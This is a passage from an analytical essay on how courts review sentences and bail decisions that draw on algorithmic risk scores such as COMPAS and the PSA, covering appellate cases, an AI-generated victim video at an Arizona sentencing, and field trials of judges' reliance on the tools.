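In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the trial judge relied on an LSI-R assessment to set the conditions of Walls's probation but would not let him see it. The Kansas Court of Appeals agreed with Walls that he could not challenge the accuracy of a document he had not seen. It vacated the sentence and returned the case to the trial court. Other Kansas courts may find the opinion persuasive but need not follow it, because it is unpublished. Walls wanted his own completed assessment, not a vendor's formula, so the case doesn't decide what a court should do about COMPAS.

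Malenchik had made a similar complaint about the scoring sheets, which his lawyer did not receive before the hearing. The Indiana justices thought it was enough that defendants get the presentence report with the results and can present evidence to dispute those results. The Kansas approach seems better for a tool like the LSI-R, because much of the score comes from an interviewer's ratings, and a lawyer who sees only the total can't tell which ratings to dispute.

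All these cases leave it to the defendant to find the fault in a tool. The Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), which concerned prison rather than sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, argued that nobody had shown that five psychological and statistical tools the federal prison service used to assess his risk worked for Indigenous people. A Canadian statute requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate, up to date and complete. The majority held that test scores count as information under this statute. It found that the service had broken its duty because it had known of the concern for years and kept using the tools without adequate research.

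The Canadian court declared that the prison service had failed to check the tools, but it did not find that they overstated Ewert's risk, and it rejected his constitutional claims. The declaration is a modest remedy for one prisoner, but it sensibly makes the prison service responsible for checking, since the service has thousands of files and can commission a study, while a defendant has one file and a few days. The Wisconsin majority likewise wrote that places using these tools must be able to maintain and monitor them, but it let judges keep using COMPAS before anyone had tested it on Wisconsin's population.

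### What a score is for if it cannot change the result

A risk score that is allowed to inform a sentence but not determine it can still determine whether some defendants go to prison. Suppose a judge refuses probation whenever a defendant's chance of reoffending seems to be above 50%. From the file alone, the judge estimates 75% for one defendant. A high score would raise that estimate to 85% and a low one would reduce it to 60%, so this defendant goes to prison either way. For another defendant, the judge estimates 45% from the file. A high score would raise that to 60% and a low one would reduce it to 30%, so whether this defendant gets prison or probation depends on the score.

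In general, information is useful for a decision only if something it might have shown would have changed that decision. A score that could never change the result would therefore be useless for reaching it, although it might still help with something else, such as how often to test for drugs. If the rule is to make sense, it must mean something less strict. Three readings are possible, and one set of invented remarks from a judge helps to separate them:

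> "This is your second burglary, and you missed several appointments when you were last on probation. But you have held a job for eight months and you have paid the victim back. I could justify either probation or two years in prison. The assessment rates you as high risk, so it will be two years. After your release you will have a year of supervision, with weekly drug tests for the same reason."

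On one reading, a judge may use a score only to corroborate a conclusion already reached from other evidence. The judge in *Loomis* later described using COMPAS this way, to reinforce the other factors. The invented judge fails this test because there was no conclusion for the score to corroborate. But a high score is useful corroboration for a prison sentence only if a low score would have counted against prison.

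Corroboration is more useful when a surprising score prompts the judge to reread the file. The judge might notice that the missed appointments all fell in the month the defendant was in hospital, and change the sentence for that reason. The score then affects what the judge looks at, but the judge bases the sentence on the evidence in the file. This is probably the best reading of "inform but not determine", though an appeals court would find it hard to tell from a transcript whether a judge had done it.

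On another reading, the score may break a tie. Whether the invented remarks pass depends on what "determinative" means. The judge could have justified two years without the score, so the sentence has enough support. But without the score the judge might well have chosen probation, and in that sense the score determined the result. The Wisconsin opinion supports both meanings. It requires other factors that independently support the sentence, but the court was also reassured by the trial judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Roggensack's distinction seems to rule out tie-breaking, since the invented judge plainly depended on the score.

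On the strictest reading, a score may affect only the conditions of supervision. An appeals court would uphold weekly drug tests based on a score, but not a two-year prison sentence. This reading fits the purpose of the tools, and an appeals court can apply it without guessing what the judge was thinking. But it would disadvantage low-risk defendants, who could not use a good score to argue for probation. This matters because placing low-risk offenders among higher-risk ones may make them more likely to reoffend, as the American Bar Association has cautioned.

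A court could try to avoid this problem by letting judges use low scores to keep people out of prison but forbidding them to hold high scores against anyone. High-scoring defendants would still be treated worse than low-scoring ones, but no worse than if the tool did not exist. This works only if judges choose a provisional sentence before they see the score, and neither *Loomis* nor *Malenchik* requires that.

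*Loomis* doesn't fit the strictest reading, because it lets courts use the score to help decide whether someone is safe to release under supervision. The opinion as a whole makes most sense if the score may be one reason among several, provided that the other reasons are enough to justify the sentence. That rule is workable, but some people will go to prison who would have received probation with a lower score. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has reason to prefer a rule closer to Indiana's, extended to cover suspended sentences too.

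### Whether written warnings help

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the Wisconsin warnings will not make judges properly sceptical, because they don't tell a judge how much to discount a score. A judge reads that some studies have "raised questions" about the scores of minority offenders, but isn't told which studies or how serious the problem is. ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. A judge who knew only that there were questions might ignore the score, give it half the weight or use it as before, and any of these would be consistent with the warning.

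The comment adds that judges are under pressure to use these tools. By 2016 Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider the results, and Washington required it where a report was available. Another pressure is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen, even when it is weak evidence. The comment favors excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting them until there are more studies.

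The best reply starts from the fact that judges without a score still predict who will reoffend, using intuition. Appel warned in *Guise* that intuitive sentencing can leave hidden bias unchecked, and that a former prosecutor's intuitions may differ from a former public defender's. Judges also get no instructions on how much weight to give other sentencing evidence, such as a tearful apology or a letter from an employer. And the warnings aren't the only safeguard, because the judge must still give independent reasons and the defence lawyer can base an argument on each warning.

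This is a good reply to the proposal to exclude the tools, but a weaker one on the warnings. Judges have met enough apologetic defendants to have some idea what an apology is worth, but they have no similar experience with an undisclosed formula, and neither side's lawyers in *Loomis* could give the justices a clear account of it. Most of the cautions also describe general faults in COMPAS, while a judge needs to know what a score of 8 means for the defendant. A presentence report could instead state how many people with that score in that state went on to reoffend, and for what kinds of offence. If nobody has collected those figures, saying so would help the judge weigh the score more than saying that some studies have raised questions.

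## How an appeals court tests whether the tool decided the sentence

An appeals court reviews a sentence without holding a new hearing. The judges read the transcript, the presentence report and the parties' other filings, and decide whether the trial judge made a mistake serious enough to require a new sentence. A defendant who challenges a risk score usually faces four questions: whether the defence objected in time, whether the information was false or something the judge had no right to use, whether the judge relied on it, and whether the sentence would have been the same anyway. Courts developed these questions in cases about misread criminal records and secret reports, long before judges used COMPAS in sentencing.

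### Late objections

Montez Guise and Sean Gordon lost their Iowa appeals because neither man's lawyer had challenged the risk tools themselves at sentencing, so the justices did not consider whether the tools' results were accurate or had affected the sentences.

Elsewhere, a defendant can sometimes raise an objection late. At Donavinn Coffee's sentencing in Milwaukee in 2016, the prosecutor told the judge about an earlier arrest for armed robbery. Police had in fact arrested Coffee on suspicion of strong-arm robbery, which involves force but no weapon, and had released him. His lawyer did not object. The lead opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Donavinn D. Coffee* (2020) excused the lawyer's silence because a lawyer who first hears a claim in the courtroom can't check it immediately. Fewer than a majority of the justices joined that part of the opinion. Its reasoning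 is less helpful to a defendant who received a score in a presentence report days before sentencing.

Arizona's courts will also hear a late complaint about a sentence, but only for "fundamental error", as the Arizona Attorney General noted in a *Petition for Review* (2023). The defendant must show that a mistake went to the foundation of the case or took away an essential right, and normally that it also did harm.

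Iowa bars a challenge first raised on appeal only if it depends on facts outside the record. An appeals judge can check a supposed arrest against a police report already in the file, but can't tell from a transcript whether a formula overstated someone's risk. Failing to object at sentencing therefore hurts a defendant most when the tool's workings are secret.

### False information and secret information

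The U.S. Supreme Court set the rule on false information in *Townsend v. Burke* (1948). A Pennsylvania judge had read out Townsend's earlier charges before sentencing him, and joked about one that involved a stolen saxophone. A magistrate had dismissed that charge, and Townsend had been acquitted of two others, but he had no lawyer to point this out. The Court overturned the sentence because the judge had pronounced it "on a foundation so extensively and materially false" that the proceedings lacked due process, not because of its length. The Wisconsin Supreme Court later adopted this wording in *State v. Lamont L. Travis*. The justices in *Townsend* added that an honest mistake of fact would not always violate due process.

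Information can also be improper without being false. In *Gardner v. Florida*, the case behind Loomis's secrecy argument, the jury had recommended life imprisonment, and the undisclosed information was a confidential section of the presentence report. Nobody had to prove the section wrong, because the defence had lost the chance to answer it and the state's supreme court had upheld the sentence without having the section in its record. The leading opinion required the full report to be in the record on appeal, because reviewing judges otherwise can't know what influenced the trial judge. *Gardner* was a death penalty case, and courts still disagree about how much of it applies to non-capital sentences.

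The easiest faults to prove in a risk score are wrong inputs, such as twelve arrests on the form when the police file shows seven, and the interviewer's mistakes in adding up the items. It is much harder to prove that a correctly calculated score is wrong. If a tool places a man in a group predicted to reoffend at a rate of 60%, staying out of trouble doesn't refute the score, because 40% of the group is expected to do the same. He would have to show that the group's actual rate was well below 60%, and researchers haven't published actual rates for most sentencing tools.

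### Proof that the judge relied on it

Wisconsin requires clear and convincing evidence that the judge "actually relied" on the false information. The defendant can meet this standard by showing that the judge gave the information "explicit attention" or "specific consideration", so that it formed part of the basis for the sentence.

Lamont Travis pleaded guilty to attempted sexual assault of a child. Prosecutors had charged him under the wrong subsection of the statute, and everyone in the courtroom wrongly believed that any prison term had to include at least five years of confinement. The judge mentioned this minimum four times at the plea hearing and four times at sentencing, then imposed eight years of confinement and ten of supervision. When the mistake came to light, the judge refused a new hearing, saying that the minimum had been "of no consequence" and that Travis's record had mainly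 determined the sentence.

The justices still found reliance in *Travis*. They held that a judge's later denial does not settle the question, and that the defendant need not find a set phrase in the transcript. One remark can be enough, as in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Larry A. Tiepelman*, where the trial judge misread a presentence report and referred to more than twenty earlier convictions, when the report showed twenty charges and five convictions.

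Wisconsin's lower courts have sometimes given more weight to the trial judge's account. A case note in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Sentencing* (2011) describes a ruling that a judge's later comments may establish that an improper factor played no part in the sentence. The note acknowledges that this may look like "an invitation to cynicism", because a judge who did use the wrong fact can thank the defence for the correction and deny having used it.

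The test also makes a sentence harder to appeal if the judge reads a score but never mentions it than if the judge discusses it openly, because the defence then has almost no material to use. In *State v. Rimmer*, the subject of another of the office's notes, also titled *Sentencing* (2011), the defendant lost even though the state conceded that the information was wrong. The court suggested that he needed something close to an explicit reference to that information. Justice Abrahamson's proposal in *Loomis*, that judges discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, would make it harder for them to leave the score unmentioned.

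### When a mistake is harmless

Once a Wisconsin defendant has proved reliance, the state has to show that the error was harmless, for example because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. The justices pointed out in *Tiepelman* that proving *prejudicial* reliance would be far harder for a defendant than proving only that the judge used the information.

An intermediate appeals court had treated the mistake about Travis's minimum as a structural error, which requires a new hearing whatever its effect. The state's supreme court disagreed and let the prosecution argue that the error was harmless, but rejected that argument. According to a summary by the Wisconsin State Public Defender, *Wisconsin supreme court sentencing based on inaccurate information is not structural error* (2013), the justices relied on the sentencing transcript and declined to speculate about what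 the judge would do at a new hearing. The eight-year sentence was longer than the supposed five-year minimum, but that did not make the error harmless. This seems right, because a judge who believes the minimum is five years may consider eight moderate.

Coffee lost at this last step. His judge had called the supposed armed robbery arrest a "significant concern" and cited it as a sign that Coffee's behaviour was getting worse, and the state conceded that the judge had relied on it. But the judge had also discussed the harm to the victims, gun violence in Milwaukee and the need to protect the public, and Coffee had shot a man who was running away. The justices held four to three that the error was harmless. The close vote suggests that the test gives little guidance when a false fact supports a conclusion that true facts also support.

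### What an independent-basis statement proves

When a judge is allowed to consider a risk score, the main evidence is usually an independent-basis statement, in which the judge states on the record the reasons, apart from the tool, that support the decision. Two invented sets of remarks, for the same defendant, file, score and sentence, show how much can depend on this statement.

> "This is your third burglary in four years. You committed it while on probation, and you had stopped seeing your probation officer two months earlier. The couple who own the house were asleep upstairs. I find that probation would not protect the public, and I sentence you to three years. I have read the assessment, which rates you as high risk. I would impose the same sentence without it. I rely on it only in requiring you to report weekly after your release."

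An appeals court applying *Loomis* would very probably uphold this sentence. The court can check each reason against the file, the reasons are enough to justify prison, and the judge used the score for a permitted purpose.

> "Your record is poor, but your lawyer has found you a place in a treatment programme, and until I opened this report I expected to give you probation. The assessment puts you at nine out of ten. I can't send someone with that score home, so I sentence you to three years in prison."

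This prison sentence should fail the test because the judge said it would have been probation without the score and gave no other reason for choosing prison. The state could rightly reply that a third burglary on probation easily justifies three years, but *Loomis* requires the judge to explain the independent reasons for the sentence.

Now suppose the first judge thought exactly what the second one said. The burglaries, the missed appointments and the sleeping couple are real. Only the judge's last two sentences, about how little the assessment mattered, are untrue, and nothing in the record would show that. The independent-basis statement therefore proves that good reasons for the sentence existed and that the judge knew them, but it is much weaker evidence that those reasons produced the sentence.

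Most files contain facts that would support several different sentences, so a judge who leans towards prison after seeing a score of nine can easily find other reasons for it, and may sincerely believe that those reasons would have been enough on their own. Nobody can check this by rerunning the hearing without the score.

Appeals courts know this and accept the statements anyway, partly because they have few alternatives. They can't question the trial judge, for the reason the U.S. Supreme Court gave in 1941 when it protected the Secretary of Agriculture from questions about how he had reached his decision. They also leave sentencing largely to the trial judge's discretion, so they uphold a sentence that the facts and the law support. And if they sent back every case in which a score might have decided the sentence, most defendants would return to the same judge, who would give the same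 reasons without mentioning the score.

Requiring judges to state their reasons in open court still has some practical value. A judge may discover that there aren't enough reasons to support the sentence, and a defence lawyer who hears a false one can object at once. The requirement tests whether the sentence is defensible, but a defendant can rarely tell from the transcript whether the score decided it.

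### The AI video in *State v. Horcasitas*

In *State v. Horcasitas*, decided on 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals considered Gabriel Horcasitas's challenge to his sentence of ten and a half years for manslaughter. He had shot Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in 2021. At sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother addressed the court in words she had written. The appeal depended on the judge's unusually frank remarks about the video.

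Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The figure in the video said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI", but also called the video "a true representation" of who he had been. It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness. Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI," and said that it felt genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched what others had told the court about him. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Lang imposed the presumptive term, the statute's standard sentence, which was also the most he could give because the state had alleged no aggravating factors.

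Horcasitas's trial lawyer told ABC News that he had received no advance notice of the video, according to WOKV. He did not object to it at the hearing, so the three appeals judges reviewed the sentence only for fundamental error. Unlike the Iowa justices, they had what they needed in the record, including the sentencing judge's reaction.

The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and it reflected what she believed he would have said. It was also consistent with a statement Pelkey had written himself. The panel replied that the video presented Wales's imaginings as Pelkey's own opinions. It compared the video with photographs from an earlier murder case that showed a dead police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to the limit of what a sentencing judge should see, but they recorded a real event. Telling the court that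 the likeness was artificial did not help. The fault, as Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, was that the video attributed to Pelkey statements he had never made. The panel did not object to the real footage of him in the same video.

The panel conceded that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but wrote that "there is no question it played a role". It found the hearing fundamentally unfair, vacated the sentence and affirmed the conviction. The family made the video after the guilty verdict, so no jury had seen it.

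It is easier to accept that the video played a role than that it harmed Horcasitas. The figure on the screen forgave him, and Lang remarked that he had not heard it ask for the maximum sentence, which ought to have helped the defence. But a likeable victim can make a killing seem worse, and the sentence was a year and a half longer than prosecutors had requested. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, although the opinion quotes several references to it. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors are appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court.

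### Why the score and the video get different tests

If the Wisconsin and Arizona courts had exchanged tests, both appeals might well have gone the other way. Loomis's judge named the risk assessment as a reason for ruling out probation, so under Arizona's test COMPAS plainly "played a role". Under Wisconsin's test, a court looking only for independent support would have found plenty for Horcasitas's sentence. CBS News reports in *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* that it was the standard term for the crime and that nine relatives and friends had described their loss.

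The courts asked different questions because they had classified the inputs differently. Pelkey's invented statements should have carried no weight, so giving them any was an error, and a judge's praise is good evidence that they carried some. A risk score may carry some weight, so the defendant has to show that it carried too much, which is seldom clear from a transcript. Even within Wisconsin, courts treat false information and risk scores differently. Under *Travis*, once the judge has relied on false information, other facts that might have justified the sentence are "irrelevant" and can help the state only if it argues that the error was harmless. Under *Loomis*, such facts are usually enough to defeat the appeal.

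Much therefore depends on whether a court calls an input unreliable or merely limited, and the line is not always obvious. Wales intends to read the same words aloud at the new hearing. Arizona law appears to allow this because the court will then know that it is hearing her opinion. Her words will be no more accurate than before, but the judge will be less likely to mistake their source. The source of a COMPAS score is clear, but its accuracy is harder to establish. The Wisconsin majority said it could not judge the science and still treated the score as a permitted input, which left defendants to bear the risk that the science was wrong.

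A good local study could change what the state must show to defeat an appeal. Suppose researchers found that Wisconsin defendants with a score of 8 reoffended half as often as the tool's published figures implied. A defendant whose judge had cited that score and those figures could argue that the sentence rested on false information. The state could then no longer defeat the appeal just by pointing to his other convictions. It would have to show that the judge would have given him the same sentence for those convictions alone.

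## What judges do when they are given a score

Researchers can estimate how a risk score changes judges' decisions on average by comparing hundreds of cases in which the judge saw a score with hundreds in which the judge didn't. Neither researchers nor an appeals court can tell what the judge in a single case would have done without the score. Most of these studies concern bail, where courts make many quick decisions and soon learn whether the person returned to court.

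### The trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score on real decisions in criminal courts. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the pretrial tool with nine factors and a public points table. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated a PSA for every one. The person deciding on bail received a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation if the case number was even, and no printout if it was odd.

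The recommendation was either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. In both groups the decision-maker also read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family or record.

The interim results cover the first arrests of 1,891 people. Judges gave signature bonds to 705 of the 948 people whose cases included the printout and 705 of the 943 whose cases did not. Missed court dates and new arrests also hardly differed between the two groups.

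Although the totals match, some decisions changed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare each decision with the PSA's recommendation, even when nobody in the courtroom had seen it. Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. Saying that judges "follow the PSA three times out of four" would therefore be accurate but misleading, because they would have agreed with it most of the time without seeing it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70%, the rate for judges without the PSA, as the rate for judges who had it.

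In the same counts, the totals stayed level because the printout left some people worse off and roughly as many better off. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the share of people who received it rose from 43% to 52%. Where it recommended a signature bond, the share who received one rose from 85% to 89%. Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

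*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), Griffin, Danser and colleagues' summary of the final results, confirms this pattern for the whole trial. The decision-makers were court commissioners, the judicial officers who hold first hearings in the county. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% of those in the printout group received signature bonds, compared with 58% in the other group. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet 28% of people in the printout group had new criminal activity before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups.

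Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have distinguished high-risk from low-risk people very well in Dane County, where people scored as high risk for missing court missed it only a little more often than those scored as low risk. Bail itself may also have had little effect. They estimate that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If that is right, even perfect predictions would have prevented few crimes or missed court dates.

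One hearing during the trial shows how the printout could still matter. In May 2018, PBS Wisconsin reports, Commissioner Brian Asmus was deciding whether to set cash bail for a man who faced several misdemeanours and had missed court once before. Asmus described it as a "close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond with no conditions. The man appeared in court two months later but broke his promise that October. If the decision was as close as Asmus thought, the recommendation may well have settled it.

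### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

It is harder to find out whether a tool improved decisions than whether it changed them. Suppose a man can't pay his bail and stays in jail. Nobody knows whether he would have committed a crime if released, so it's impossible to tell whether setting bail was a mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Comparing him with released people who had the same score doesn't solve it, because the judge may have detained him for a reason the data don't contain, such as a threat he made to a witness.

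The trial's design gets around part of this problem. A commissioner can make two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then offends, or demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only the signature-bond errors are visible. But because the case numbers split people at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If more of those people receive signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must have faced unnecessary cash bail there, by the same amount. So:

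*change in error rate = change in the share released who offend − change in the share released who don't*

In the interim figures from Imai and colleagues, 22.4% of people were released on a signature bond and then had new criminal activity when judges had no printout, and 52.4% were released on one and did not. With the printout, the shares were 21.3% and 53.1%. The first share fell by 1.1 percentage points and the second rose by 0.7, a total improvement of less than two points, which is well within what chance could produce in groups this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using more elaborate estimates, also found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

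They also estimated that if the commissioners had followed every recommendation, more people would have faced unnecessary cash bail than under the commissioners' own decisions. In Dane County, then, there was often a good case for overriding the tool's recommendations.

### A larger trial in Utah

A second randomised trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, found a larger effect on decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. The judges made the first bail decision from an online file, without a hearing. They read the charges, the officer's statement and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. For a random selection of defendants, they also received the PSA.

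Dane County's commissioners had been more lenient than the tool, but Utah's judges were much stricter. Without the PSA, judges required cash bail in 52.7% of all cases when the tool would have recommended release without bail. With the PSA, that figure was 46.1%. The share of all defendants who did not have to pay cash rose from about 18% to about 24%.

The missing hearing may explain the larger effect, since a judge who hears no lawyers has less to weigh against a recommendation. The judges' starting point may also explain it, because judges who require cash bail from most people have more room to become lenient. The trial can't separate these explanations. Even in Utah, judges who saw a recommendation to release someone without cash bail usually rejected it.

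Whether the Utah change was an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. The more harmful it is, the better the decisions made with the PSA look. Imai and colleagues add that the usual kind of risk score estimates what a person will do if released, but not whether bail would make a difference, which the judge also needs to know. Of two defendants with the same high score, one might stay out of trouble only if a judge required cash bail, while the other would reoffend either way. The judge has a reason to set bail for the first and hardly any for the second.

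### Virginia's sentencing scores

The best field evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia. In the early 2000s, the state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for non-violent felonies and sexual offences, but left the final decision to judges. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for non-violent offenders who scored below a cut-off. For sexual offenders, a score above a cut-off raised the top of the recommended sentencing range.

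Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below a cut-off with people just above it. Defendants whose scores differ by one point are likely to be similar, so a noticeable difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Non-violent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sexual offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

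Judges paid attention to the scores but often disagreed with the recommendations, and fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. The researchers estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing changes over time for defendants who were eligible for a risk assessment with changes for those who were not. For non-violent offenders, jail and prison time shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones, while the total stayed about the same. Reoffending should have fallen if the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 journal version also found no detectable gains in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

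Young defendants benefited most clearly from overrides. Most risk scores weigh age heavily, so people under 23 tended to score high, but judges often spared them incarceration. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points.

These overrides illustrate another difficulty for researchers, the omitted payoff problem. A judge may agree that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that someone so young deserves less punishment. A researcher who assumes that judges care only about risk will count the lighter sentence as a bad prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a well-known simulation of bail decisions in which an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%. The problem is smaller there because the simulation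 used courts where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. But Stevenson and Doleac suspect that reluctance to jail the young affects bail decisions too, and that such studies therefore overstate how badly judges predict.

Some overrides are harder to defend. Judges tended to give married and employed defendants more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, and black defendants longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities statewide, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. But racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were also more willing to excuse a high score if the defendant was white.

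Another unexpected result was that sentences for sexual offences became shorter overall, even though the new guidelines could only raise the recommended range. One possible reason is that leniency was politically safer when a judge could point to an official low-risk score. Many of the judges interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more harm than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

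### Which judges improve on the algorithm

An override helps if the judge has useful information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested how often that happens in a large mid-Atlantic city with a long-standing bail algorithm. The law there lets bail judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, so there is less reason to worry that they were weighing anything else.

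The researchers asked whether each judge could have seen less misconduct by letting the algorithm choose which people to release, while releasing the same number. Keeping the number equal matters because a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by detaining more people. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so the behavior of people released by a lenient judge gave some indication of how similar people detained by a strict judge would have behaved.

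By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, but the sample had only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so this group was very small.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. After hearing a case in which someone on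 release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The weaker judges were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

This result looks different from the one in Dane County, where following the tool every time would have produced more unnecessary bail. The studies used different tools, places and methods, so neither shows that judges in general are better or worse than algorithms. Both show that counting overrides is a poor way to judge whether they were wise. If a judge departed from the tool in 30% of cases, a court administrator could not tell from that figure whether the judge had noticed something important or was reacting to recent news.

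### Experiments with people who aren't judges

Laboratory experiments allow tighter control, because the researcher knows what happened in every case and can show the same case with and without advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two from 2019. In one, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the other, Green and Chen found that people given the advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

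The participants were lay people, so these results don't show how much a judge would defer. Judges have seen many defendants and may trust their own experience more. They may also worry about being blamed for a release, which an anonymous participant has no reason to do. Such experiments tend to present a short, tidy set of relevant facts, while a judge hears arguments, reads police reports and sees the defendant's behaviour in court. The 7% figure is useful evidence that people don't automatically copy a machine's answer, but it would be a mistake to apply it to courts.

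Other field studies are inconclusive. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending where courts and agencies used risk tools. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For example, a court that adopts a risk tool may be changing other policies at the same time.

None of the field studies described here tested written warnings. Although Dane County is in Wisconsin, the cautions in *Loomis* apply to presentence reports, not bail printouts. The trials compared having a score with not having one, so they can't show whether reading the cautions would lead a judge to give a score less weight.

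### Whether judges rely on the tools too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available studies show little sign of over-reliance. Judges often override the tools, and the effects on decisions are modest. In Virginia the influence of the scores faded, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing over their work. Their conclusion is reasonable for the tools as a whole, though they acknowledge that the best studies cover only a few of them, almost all in the United States.

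Kentucky is the main contrary case. Bail judges there received an explicit recommendation from an algorithm in some cases but not in others, so Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) points out that judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions did not. The recommendation may have worked by letting judges share the blame if a release went badly, much like the political cover that may explain Virginia's shorter sentences for sexual offences.

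Elections can push judges towards detention instead. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Better advice from the tool probably does not explain the increase. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety.

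These cases give reason to doubt that frequent overrides prove judges are in charge. Overrides do show that judges feel free to disagree, as the advisory standard requires, but a judge who rejects a third of the recommendations may have accepted the rest without reading the file. Frequent agreement doesn't prove deference either, since a judge may have studied each case and independently reached the recommended answer nearly every time. Dane County's commissioners, for example, agreed with the PSA about 70% of the time without seeing it.

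A score with a small average effect can still decide some people's cases. Near the Virginia cut-off for sexual offences, about six in every hundred people were locked up who would probably have avoided it if they had scored just below the line. The score was determinative for them, if "determinative" means that the decision would otherwise have been different. They would find it very hard to appeal on this ground, because the statistics can be used to estimate how many people were affected but not to identify them.

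## Written rules that reserve legal decisions to people

Legislatures and court authorities have begun to write the advisory standard into statutes, court rules and policies. Most of these cover other software as well as risk scores, and most leave the decision to a person, but they differ in what they forbid. A rule that software must not be the "sole basis" for a decision allows much more than a rule that it must not determine the decision.

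### Virginia: from "sole basis" to "involvement"

Virginia's law on AI in criminal justice began as House Bill 1642. An early text from the Virginia General Assembly provided that an AI tool's recommendations "shall not be the sole basis" for a decision, though they could inform a final decision "made by a human". An official could easily satisfy that requirement. If a parole official reads a recommendation to refuse parole and also notices that the prisoner once broke a prison rule, the refusal has two bases, even if the violation alone would never have led to it.

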